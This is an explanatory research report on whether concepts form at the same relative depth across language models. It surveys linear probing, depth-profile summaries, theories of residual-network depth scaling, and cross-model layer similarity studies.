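# Do concepts form at the same relative depth in different language models?

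## What it means for a concept to form at a depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next fragment of a text. It processes the text in a fixed series of steps called layers. A small research model may have six, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. By inspecting the numbers that the network computes partway through, researchers can often tell whether a review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or whether a prompt looks like a test rather than real use. Their accuracy depends on the layer. In the first few layers, a simple classifier may do little better than chance, while some layers later the same kind may be right nine times in ten. People then say, rather loosely, that the concept has formed. Whether it forms at the same fraction of the way through different models is an open question.

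### From text to a depth profile

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each one, called the token's embedding. For each token, every layer then computes an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the embedding and the updates the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

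Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a concept can remain readable many layers after the one that produced it. The individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for a concept along a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers.

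Researchers also need a working definition of the concept, which in practice comes from two sets of labelled examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews for sentiment, and true and false answers to the same questions for truthfulness. It took the activation at the last token of each text, while other researchers average over all the tokens.

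A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that turns an activation into a score. One way to build a probe for truth without training is to subtract the average activation of false statements, μ⁻, from the average activation of true statements, μ⁺. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, write this difference-of-means direction as θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The score of a new activation h is the dot product θ·h, which is large when h lies far along the direction. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which trains the weights to separate the two classes. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate.

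AUROC measures how well a probe separates positive examples from negative ones. Unlike the share of examples the probe gets right, it doesn't depend on where the cut-off between "yes" and "no" is set. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

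To get a depth profile, a researcher runs each example through the model once, saves the activations at every layer, and fits a separate probe at each layer on some of the examples. The researcher then tests each probe on the remaining examples and plots its score against the layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced this method for image classifiers. In ResNet-50, one such classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the sixteenth.

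Alain and Bengio interpret such a curve as showing that information becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract in later layers, since those layers cannot contain more information about the input than the input itself. "Forming" therefore means becoming readable by a simple probe, and a concept that has not formed at layer 5 may still be there in a form the probe cannot read.

In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) found an unusually clear peak in how well speech sounds can be read from a model's layers. They played recorded speech to Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that accepts sound directly, and trained linear probes at each layer to identify which of 57 speech sounds was present. The score (macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.04 at the embedding, peaked at 0.65 at layer 11, and fell to 0.13 at layer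 24 and 0.08 at the end. They used the same examples and train-test splits at every layer, and a control with shuffled labels stayed near 0.016.

### Four ways to read the profile

Comparing models means boiling each curve down to a number, and researchers use at least four.

Onset depth is the first relative depth at which a probe reaches a chosen accuracy threshold. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, takes the first layer with an accuracy of at least 60%, where chance is 50%, and divides by the number of layers. The threshold is arbitrary and can decide the result. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that sentiment probes are already 81% to 89% accurate at layer 0 in four diffusion language models, which produce text by gradual refinement instead of word by word. A 60% threshold would therefore place every onset at layer 0. A 90%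 threshold would separate the models, because the two larger ones reach it by layer 8, where the two smaller ones, with 12 layers each, have reached only 82% and 85%.

Peak depth is the relative depth of the layer with the highest score, which most papers call the "best layer". It suits a curve with one peak. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart the two classes lie at each layer, for seven concepts in 35 models, and found an average of 2.2 separate regions per concept and model. His detector accepts very small bumps, so the count is generous, but peak depth still leaves out part of the curve's shape.

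The centre of mass uses the whole curve. It is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its accuracy:

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

Here a_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and dividing the result by the number of layers gives a relative depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used an earlier, related measure in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They gave one probe access to all layers at once, let it learn a weight for each, and averaged the layer numbers using those weights.

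On the fourth reading, a concept forms at the depth where it affects behaviour. Probe scores can't measure this depth; measuring it requires changing the activations and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt with a false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token shows which activations the answer depends on.

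This depth can differ from the peak. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. The layer where a probe read emotion best ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the depth, while the layer where adding an emotion direction changed the output most ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. The sample is small, and in one model the best-read layer came before the best-steered one instead of after it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B a probe works throughout layers 0 to 15, but the strongest causal effect is at layer 5, where the probe's score is not distinctive.

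### When the profile is flat

Unlike the profile for speech sounds, many profiles climb early and then stay level. Which layer in the level stretch has the peak is nearly random. In a hypothetical ten-layer model, testing the same probes twice, each time on 1,000 fresh examples, could put the peak at two different layers.

| Layer | Accuracy, test A | Accuracy, test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.560 |
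| 2 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| 6 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| 7 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 8 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| 9 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.939 | 0.938 |

With a standard of 0.8, onset is at layer 3 in both tests, a relative depth of 0.3. The peak is at layer 8 in test A and layer 5 in test B, which are relative depths of 0.8 and 0.5. In test A, accuracy at layer 8 is higher than at layer 5 by only three examples out of 1,000, while the sampling error on each accuracy is about 0.0075, or seven to eight examples. A researcher who used the peak to compare two identical copies of a model, running test A on one and test B on the other, would report that the concept forms much later in the first.

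The centre of mass is 5.83 in both tests, but it is steady because even a useless probe scores about 0.5, so every layer adds weight to the average whether or not it carries the concept. If the concept were absent until layer 6, with accuracy at 0.50 for the first five layers and 0.94 for the other five, the centre of mass would rise only to 6.26. Subtracting 0.5 from each layer's accuracy before averaging gives 6.3 for test A and 8.0 for the late-forming concept, a gap that reflects the difference in depth much better.

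Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed for relations between words, such as synonym and antonym, in three models with 6, 12 and 32 layers. The centre of mass was at a relative depth of about 0.5 for every relation in every model, while the peaks varied and had wide error bars. Peak accuracy exceeded the average over layers by only 0.02 to 0.07 in most cases. Curves that flat would put the centre of mass near the middle in almost any model, so the agreement between models is weak evidence of where the relations form.

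In real models, plateaus can span many layers, sometimes nearly all of them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports detection scores for about 175 concepts in four models, and the average score is between 0.85 and 0.92 at every layer of every model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 at several late layers on a set of simple true and false statements, and notes that choosing a best layer among them is arbitrary. For one of the five properties in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the layers with scores within the margin of error of the peak span nearly the whole network.

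Picking the layer with the highest score also overstates that score, because the layer came first partly by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation by choosing the layer on some of the data and scoring it on the rest, and found it to be between 0.001 and 0.019. That is a small error in accuracy, but on a plateau, where neighboring layers score almost the same, it is larger than the differences that determine which layer comes first. Deeper models also offer more layers to pick from, unless the same number is probed in each model, as in that study, which probed twelve.

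Other measurements can partly solve this problem. Along with the peak, Rahul and colleagues report the earliest layer whose accuracy is within one standard error of it and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of it. In the invented example, with the sampling error of 0.0075, the earliest layer is layer 5 in both tests and the range is layers 4 to 10. Reblitz-Richardson instead adds random noise to the activations and records how much it takes to break the probe, which can distinguish layers that have equal accuracy. This method has to correct for the size of the activations, which were about eight times larger in late layers of the model he studied than in early ones, so a fixed amount of noise made the late layers look more robust than they were. Even where the accuracy curve is flat, the direction that carries the concept can change from layer to layer.

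### Counting layers

Researchers calculate relative depth in slightly different ways. Aiersilan includes the embedding, so a model with L layers has L + 1 sets of activations, numbered from 0 for the embedding to L for the last layer. Henry leaves the embedding out and numbers the first layer's output 0. Diera and Scherp also count from 0 but divide by L − 1, so the last layer has a depth of exactly 1. Sadeghi and Becker count from 0 too, and give layer 14 of 32 a depth of about 0.44, which is 14/32. By Aiersilan's count, the same activations have a depth of 15/32, or 0.47.

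The convention for calculating relative depth hardly matters in a 32-layer model, but in a six-layer model it can put the output of the third layer at 3/6 = 0.50, 2/5 = 0.40 or 2/6 = 0.33. Comparisons between small and large models across papers should therefore use numbers converted to one convention. In this report, relative depth is the layer number divided by L, the number of layers, with the embedding at 0.

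### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that concepts form at the same relative depth can mean three things. The strongest version is that each concept forms at the same fraction of the depth in every model. A weaker version is that concepts form in the same order, though the spacing may differ. The weakest is that they form in the same broad band, such as the middle half of the network, which is much easier to satisfy than the other two. The first version implies the other two, but concepts can form in the same order without falling in the same band, and vice versa.

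The strong version goes back to Tenney and colleagues, who compared 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. Both versions handled tasks in roughly the same order, from identifying grammatical categories such as parts of speech in the earlier layers to linking mentions of the same person or thing in the later ones. Each task also fell at roughly the same fraction of the model's depth. However, the comparison covered only two models, which shared a design and a developer.

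Relative depth matches less well across models from different developers. Aiersilan looked for the concept of truthfulness in three models, using three sets of ordinary-language examples. The best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral (0.41 to 0.56 of the depth) and 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen (0.68 to 0.89). These ranges do not overlap, so the same-fraction claim fails on these numbers, although Aiersilan describes the results as a consistent band and they do all fall between 40% and 90% of the depth. The order in which the example sets peak also varies. With linear probes, the best layer for the example set FEVER comes last of the three in Llama and first in Mistral, although both models have 32 layers. Since these are peaks, some of the disagreement may come from the chance variation described above. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a starker gap, with the signal for programming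 concepts clearest around layers 17 to 19 in a Qwen model and layers 6 to 7 in a DeepSeek model.

These claims imply different amounts of work for someone moving an activation monitor to a new model. Such a monitor runs a probe while the model is in use and raises an alarm when the probe's score gets too high. Suppose the probe reads layer 13 of Llama's 32, the best layer for one truthfulness test, and the operator switches to Qwen, which has 28 layers. If the same-fraction claim held, the operator could multiply 13/32 by 28 and fit a new probe at layer 11 without searching. Qwen's actual peak on that test was layer 19. If only the order carried over, the operator could locate an easy concept with plentiful examples, such as sentiment, and use its position to help find a concept with few examples. If only a band carried over, the operator would have to search the band, and would need enough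 labelled examples to tell which of its layers works best in the new model.

Choosing a layer other than the best one matters less when performance varies little with depth. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a depth of about 0.44 in advance for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at that depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. A monitor can therefore work well at a fixed relative depth even if the concepts form at different depths, as long as the models' performance plateaus overlap.

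## Why a fixed relative depth might or might not be expected

The design of a transformer does not tie a concept to a particular fraction of the model's depth. There are theoretical reasons to expect some regularity, but they lead to three different rules.

A concept that forms at layer 12 of a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B could form at different layers in an 80-layer model such as Llama's 70B version, depending on what determines its position. If the deeper model does the same computation in smaller steps, the concept forms at the same relative depth, which is layer 30. If the concept depends on how many steps have passed since the input, it stays at layer 12. If it depends on how many layers remain before the output, it stays 20 layers from the end, at layer 60. The table gives the relative depths in parentheses and adds a 16-layer model.

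| Rule | 32 layers | 80 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 12 (0.375) | 30 (0.375) | 6 (0.375) |
| Counting from the input | 12 (0.375) | 12 (0.15) | 12 (0.75) |
| Counting from the output | 12 (0.375) | 60 (0.75) | no such layer |

A 16-layer model has no layer 20 layers before its end, so it cannot be true for every concept that the number of layers between where it forms and the output is the same in models of every size.

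### Smaller steps along the same path

The argument for stretching starts from the fact that each layer adds an update to the residual stream. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, treat this as a case of Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation: compute the direction of travel, take a short step, and repeat. Dividing each update by the number of layers makes the step size explicit:

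$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{L}\, f\!\left(h_l, \tfrac{l}{L}\right)$$

Now let s = l/L, the relative depth. Each layer moves s forward by 1/L and changes h by f/L, so the change in h per unit of s is f. As L grows, the activations approach the solution of

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = f(h, s), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The equation does not contain the number of layers, so a 32-layer network and an 80-layer network that approximate it both pass close to h(0.375), the first after 12 layers and the second after 30. If a concept becomes readable at that point, it does so at the same relative depth in both.

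However, the derivation requires both networks to have the same f, and it covers only one training recipe at several depths. Models from different developers differ in width, data and training settings, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect their equations to match. Stretching is therefore mainly a prediction about models of different sizes within the same family.

Even within one recipe, the layers have to approach a common path as their number grows. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded the distance between a network's activations and the solution of the equation:

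$$\left\| h_l - h(l/L) \right\| \le \frac{C}{L} \cdot \frac{e^{K}-1}{2K}$$

K bounds how strongly an update responds to a change in the activation, and C measures how sharply the path bends. If C stays constant as the number of layers L grows, the gap shrinks as 1/L. If neighbouring layers make unrelated updates, C can grow in proportion to L, and the gap may not shrink.

In one of their examples, each layer has a single weight, alternately +1 and −1, and adds the square of that weight, divided by L, to the stream. Starting from 0, the network ends at 1 whatever its depth. If an equation instead varies the weight smoothly from each layer's value to the next, the weight passes through zero and the solution ends at 1/3. Yet the network stretches perfectly, because the stream has reached s after any fraction s of its layers. A smooth equation is therefore sufficient for stretching but not necessary.

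Standard training starts every layer from independent random weights, so the weights don't vary smoothly from layer to layer. Random updates partly cancel, so the updates from L layers add up to only about √L times one update. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved that before training, updates need to be scaled by a factor of about 1/√L. With a much larger factor the activations explode, and with a much smaller one the input passes through almost unchanged. With the 1/√L factor, the network approaches a stochastic differential equation as L grows, and its path is randomly perturbed at every depth. Relative depth still measures progress along such a path, but two networks with different random weights follow different paths. The factor 1/L gives an ordinary differential equation only if neighbouring layers start with related weights.

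Training can remove that last requirement. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) analyses networks that start from independent weights with updates of order 1/L. At first these networks barely change their input, as Marion and colleagues' result implies, but after a fixed number of training steps they approach a single path that does not depend on the random initial weights. The error is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM), where M is the number of units in each layer. The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second is sampling noise. This noise averages out over all LM units, so the path as a whole is smooth even though single layers can be erratic. The analysis holds the embedding fixed, whereas real training changes it. If the result carried over anyway, repeated runs of the same training recipe would form a concept at nearly the same relative depth, with closer agreement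 in larger models.

### Whether language models take such steps

Most of this theory concerns networks with an explicit depth factor, and the standard transformer setup has none. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiplied each update by L^−α and compared α = 0.5 with α = 1 and with the standard setup. The best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128 only with α = 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also reports that, in GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate is stable with this kind of scaling and drifts with the main alternative. A learning rate that works at every depth suggests that training follows a similar course at every depth, which would have to be true for deeper models to be stretched versions of shallower ones. This evidence is indirect and doesn't cover models trained the standard way. For residual networks in general,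 *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports that trained weights can lead to an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither.

Even so, each layer seems to make a smaller change in deeper trained language models. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia, a family of open research models. Averaged over the middle layers, the angle falls roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. But updates from neighbouring layers point in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they would point in similar ones. Liu and colleagues propose that the middle layers act as an average. Each layer computes a rough estimate of the same overall change and contributes 1/L of it, and the errors partly cancel.

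The two pictures predict different rates at which the loss, the model's prediction error, falls with the number of layers, L. On a smooth path, each layer has an error of order 1/L². If these errors are independent, their total grows as √L times the error of one layer, which gives L^(−3/2). Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/L³. With averaging, each layer contributes an error of order 1/L, so the total is L^(−1/2) and this part of the loss falls as 1/L. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value of 1 that averaging predicts.

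That is much closer to averaging, but the exponent can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' small test networks, students of a smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training and reached 3 only later. Progress was slowest when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues discount incomplete training as an explanation because they are interested in models that have finished training, but it is less clear to an outsider whether the Chinchilla models count as finished in this sense.

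The dispute has limited bearing on where a concept forms, because under either account the middle of the network stretches as models get deeper. If every middle layer supplies 1/L of the change, three eighths of the layers supply three eighths of it, however many layers the model has. Liu and colleagues also allow for groups of layers that have different functions and grow in proportion to the model, which would keep the boundaries between groups at the same relative depths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a consistent result, that linear maps between a small and a large Qwen model work best between layers at the same relative depth.

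### A minimum number of steps

A different argument supports counting layers from the input. A layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, so some computations need a minimum number of layers. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Lopez" and later "Marta" again, and the model should predict "Lopez". One layer can label each token with the token before it, and the next layer can then search for the token labelled "Marta". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot do this unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model needs to be. In practice, a feature that depends on this computation cannot form before layer 2, whether the model has 32 layers or 80.

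Questions that chain together more facts take more layers to answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" For questions with four such links, they swapped in activations from a question with a different intermediate person. Changing the first person in the chain affected the answer most at layer 1, changing the second did so mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later people did so in later layers.

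They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers. For a chain of k links, in the worst case and if the model's attention pattern does not depend on the starting person,

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

where p is the number of bits per activation value, d the width and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof counts information: each layer can pass on only so many bits about the chain, and longer chains can have more possible outcomes to tell apart. For the smallest GPT-2 (width 768, 12 heads) with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the bound calls for a second layer only when the chain has more than 1.18 million links. It establishes that the requirement grows linearly with k, but the evidence for one link every layer or two comes from the experiment.

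Some chains need fewer layers than links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies chains whose links all appear in the prompt. All tokens can then follow their links at once, and each further round can double the distance covered, so eight links take about three rounds. The number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of links. The proof that it can't grow more slowly relies on a widely used but unproven conjecture about parallel computing.

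All these results limit only how early a concept can form, and a model can always form it later. Our concept would stay at layer 12 in an 80-layer model only if it needed all 12 steps, or if training reliably made the model form it as early as possible. Large pretrained models show little sign of that. Liu and colleagues found that updates throughout the middle layers are smaller in deeper models. If deeper models kept the early layers of shallower ones and added new layers on top, early updates would be equally large in both. Csordás and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems and questions with more links did not shift the influential computation to later layers, though they used only 20 examples per level of difficulty. Models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use later layers for later steps, as did Yao and colleagues' models. Step counting may therefore describe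 models trained on one kind of reasoning well but general models poorly.

### Working back from the output

A language model's last layer must leave the residual stream in a form that the output step can turn into next-token probabilities. Features that help with this, such as whether the next token should be a full stop, might sit a fixed number of layers from the end.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers of Pythia-6.9B mostly favour very common tokens, and that almost 80% of those guesses have changed by the final layer. This doesn't show how many layers the revision takes, but Csordás and colleagues have better evidence on that. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on the processing of later tokens, and that the model's provisional prediction starts to resemble the final one around the middle. In the 8B version,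 where they erased individual tokens' activations instead, the second half again had little effect. If both models start preparing the output near the middle, this stage takes about 40 layers in the 70B model and 16 in the 8B model, so it stretches with the model's depth.

The very last layers are a better candidate for a stage with a fixed number of layers. In the 70B model, their contributions grow again after declining in the second half, and in Pythia the last layer turns the residual stream by nearly a right angle at every model size. Which rule applies may also depend on the prompt. Sentiment in a film review is a property of the text, but when the prompt asks whether the review is positive and the next token must be "yes" or "no", the model also uses sentiment to prepare its output. A probe on the final token could detect either the sentiment of the text or the answer being prepared.

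### Different rules for different layers

These rules can hold together if each governs a different part of the network. Pythia's first layer, like its last, makes a large turn at every model size, while the middle layers take smaller steps in deeper models. Experiments that skip layers, which Csordás and colleagues review, likewise find the two ends more sensitive than the middle. Suppose, then, that the first a layers and the last b layers do fixed jobs and only the rest stretches. A concept at layer l in the stretching part of an L-layer model moves, in a model with L′ layers, to

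$$l' = a + (l-a)\,\frac{L'-a-b}{L-a-b}$$

If four layers at each end stay fixed as a model grows from 32 layers to 80, the middle grows from 24 layers to 72. A concept at layer 12 then moves to layer 28, and its relative depth falls from 0.375 to 0.35, a difference that most probing studies could not detect. A feature at layer 2 stays there, so its relative depth falls from 0.06 to 0.025. Relative depth would change more in small models. In a 12-layer model, the same formula puts the middle-layer concept at about layer 5.3, a relative depth of 0.44. A concept in the middle could therefore appear to keep its relative depth across large models but still shift in small ones.

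Step counting can also apply within the stretching part, where it fixes the order of steps. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name, and restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving facts about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city. The extraction has to come after the retrieval, but that order doesn't determine how many layers either step occupies.

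Shared training data could lead models to form concepts in the same order but at different relative depths. Models that learn from similar text have to handle similar dependencies. For example, a model must combine the words "not" and "bad" before it can judge a review that calls a film "not bad". But suppose two 32-layer models each do three jobs in the same order, using 4, 8 and 20 layers in one model and 10, 14 and 8 in the other. The second job finishes at layer 12 in one and layer 24 in the other, or 0.375 and 0.75 of the depth. Width, architecture and the mix of training data could all affect how the layers are divided. The order can also vary when two concepts do not depend on each other, as with a text's language and its sentiment in some simple examples.

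The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a similar representation of the world, also does not specify the layer at which each part of that representation appears. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, describe a shared progression that is "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. This would preserve the order of concepts but not necessarily their relative depths.

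## Comparing whole layers across models

Researchers can test how closely the layers of two models match by relative depth without first choosing a concept. They run the same texts through both models and check, for every pair of layers with one from each model, whether texts that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. If the layer 40% of the way through one model usually most resembles the layer 40% of the way through the other, that supports the idea that layers match by relative depth.

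### Neighbours instead of numbers

Comparing the activations number by number would not work. Models differ in width, and even at equal widths the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Comparing the relations between texts avoids both problems. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this with a measure called mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity. For each text, one lists the k other texts with the closest activations at layer f of the first model, does the same at layer g of the second model, and counts how many texts are on both lists. For n texts, the score is

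$$S_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^f(i)\cap N_k^g(i)\right|}{k}$$

where N with superscript f is the list for text i at layer f. A score of 1 means that every text has the same k neighbours in both layers, and 0 means that no text shares any. Here is an invented example with five texts and k = 2.

| Text | Neighbours in layer f | Neighbours in layer g | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
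| A | B, C | B, D | 1 |
| B | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C | B, D | D, E | 1 |
| D | C, E | C, E | 2 |
| E | C, D | A, D | 1 |

The layers share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. That is only 0.2 above chance, because each text has only four possible neighbours and two random lists would share half their entries on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level is k/(n − 1) for n texts with k neighbours each. With k = 10 and n = 2,048, it is about 0.005.

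The best-known alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for comparing networks. For each layer, CKA subtracts the average activation and then tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of examples. It scores how closely the two layers' tables match from 0 to 1, much like a correlation. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by a constant does not change the score. Unlike the neighbour count, CKA depends on how large the similarities are, and the directions in which the activations vary most contribute most to the score.

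Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and it identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. When they compared networks of different depths, the deeper networks' new layers were "effectively inserted in between the old layers", as stretching predicts. But when they made a plain image network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one, and a probe's accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through. The added layers had moved the point where the image's class became readable to an earlier relative depth. Networks with residual connections, which transformers also have, did not show this problem.

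### The diagonal in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein used mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity, with k = 10, to compare 24 open models from five developers. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. One of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. Wolfram and Schein ran each model on 2,048 randomly sampled texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages dominated by news articles, and recorded the activations at the last token of each text after every layer. For each pair of models, they made a table of the similarity between each layer of one and each layer of the other.

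In these tables, the high scores run along the diagonal, which means that layers resemble those at a similar relative depth in the other model. The best matches are about as close in the middle of the network as at the ends. Changing k raises or lowers the scores, but the diagonal remains, even at k = 1.

The paper's opening example is an article about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of the article's 10 nearest neighbours. These texts have little to do with climbing, but many end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share 6 of 10 neighbours, this time without an obvious common feature. None of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 was a neighbour at layer 10. The article's neighbours change a lot within a model, but some of the same changes occur in both models, even though they come from different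 companies.

To test whether the diagonal could be due to chance, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score in a band around it with the average elsewhere. The band had the higher average for every pair of models. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so an ordinary significance test, which treats the cells as independent, would overstate the significance of this difference. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, which copies overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells from the real table and pastes them at random into a new one. This preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers but breaks up any large pattern.

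They made 100,000 scrambled tables for each pair of models. The p-value is the fraction of those tables in which the gap between the band and the rest was at least as large as in the real table. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, and for most pairs no scrambled table reached the real gap. With blocks of 10 × 10 cells, the largest p-value was 0.0154. The pairs overlap, since the 24 models include several base models and their fine-tuned versions, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the diagonal.

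### How much the diagonal leaves open

A real diagonal is not necessarily a proportional one. When two models have different numbers of layers, their table is a rectangle, and "on the diagonal" needs a definition. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, Wolfram and Schein count layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one as on the diagonal when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

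For two models with 32 layers each, this leaves only the pairs with equal layer numbers. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, each Mistral layer can pair with 49 Llama layers. Mistral's layer 16, halfway through the model, can pair with any Llama layer from 16 to 64, or from 0.2 to 0.8 of Llama's depth.

The band is wide enough to contain the predictions of all three rules from the theory. One rule counts layers from the input and pairs layer j with layer j, along the band's lower edge. Another counts from the output and pairs layer j with layer j + 48, along the upper edge. The stretching rule pairs layer j with layer 2.5j, which lies between the two. When the models have the same number of layers, the three rules make identical predictions. The test therefore shows that later layers tend to match later layers, but it doesn't show which rule they follow.

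The opening example doesn't settle the matter either. It pairs Llama's layer 10 of 32, at 0.31 of the depth, with Gemma's layer 20 of 42, at 0.48. At equal relative depth, Llama's layer 10 would match Gemma's layer 13. In both of the example's pairs, the Gemma layer is numbered 10 higher than the Llama layer, and Gemma has 10 more layers, so the paired layers are the same number of layers from the output. But the pairs are round-numbered illustrations and may not be the best matches, so they are not good evidence for matching layers by distance from the output.

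Wolfram and Schein provide more direct evidence by matching each layer of one model to the most similar layer of another and plotting the depth of the match. They report that the matches do not deviate far from proportionality in any pair of models, but they do not quantify the deviation. When several neighboring layers are similar, which one is the best match depends partly on chance, as does the location of the peak in a flat probe profile.

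Their description of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B suggests that the deviation can be large. The early layers appear to match almost one to one, many middle layers of Llama correspond to a few in Mistral, and the late layers are all fairly similar to one another, which blurs the diagonal there. They call this pattern typical and say the one-to-one match covers the first 15 to 20 layers. If layer 15 matches layer 15, the same stage of processing occurs at 0.47 of Mistral's depth and 0.19 of Llama's. A probe moved from Mistral's layer 15 to the same relative depth in Llama would be at layer 37 or 38.

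The effect would carry over to later layers. If the first 15 layers match exactly and the rest stretch evenly, Mistral's remaining 17 layers correspond to Llama's remaining 65, or about 3.8 Llama layers each. Mistral's layer 20 then corresponds to Llama's layer 34, so a relative depth of 0.63 in Mistral becomes 0.43 in Llama. This shift would be easy to detect, whereas the shift in the earlier calculation, which fixed only four layers at each end, was too small for most probing studies to detect.

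Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model has to parse its input and needs about the same number of layers to do so, whatever its size, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress. Liu and colleagues similarly predict that if networks build features in stages and add new stages on top, their early layers should match at equal layer numbers. But they also found smaller steps in deeper Pythia models, which counts against this, as do Csordás and colleagues' linear maps between Qwen models.

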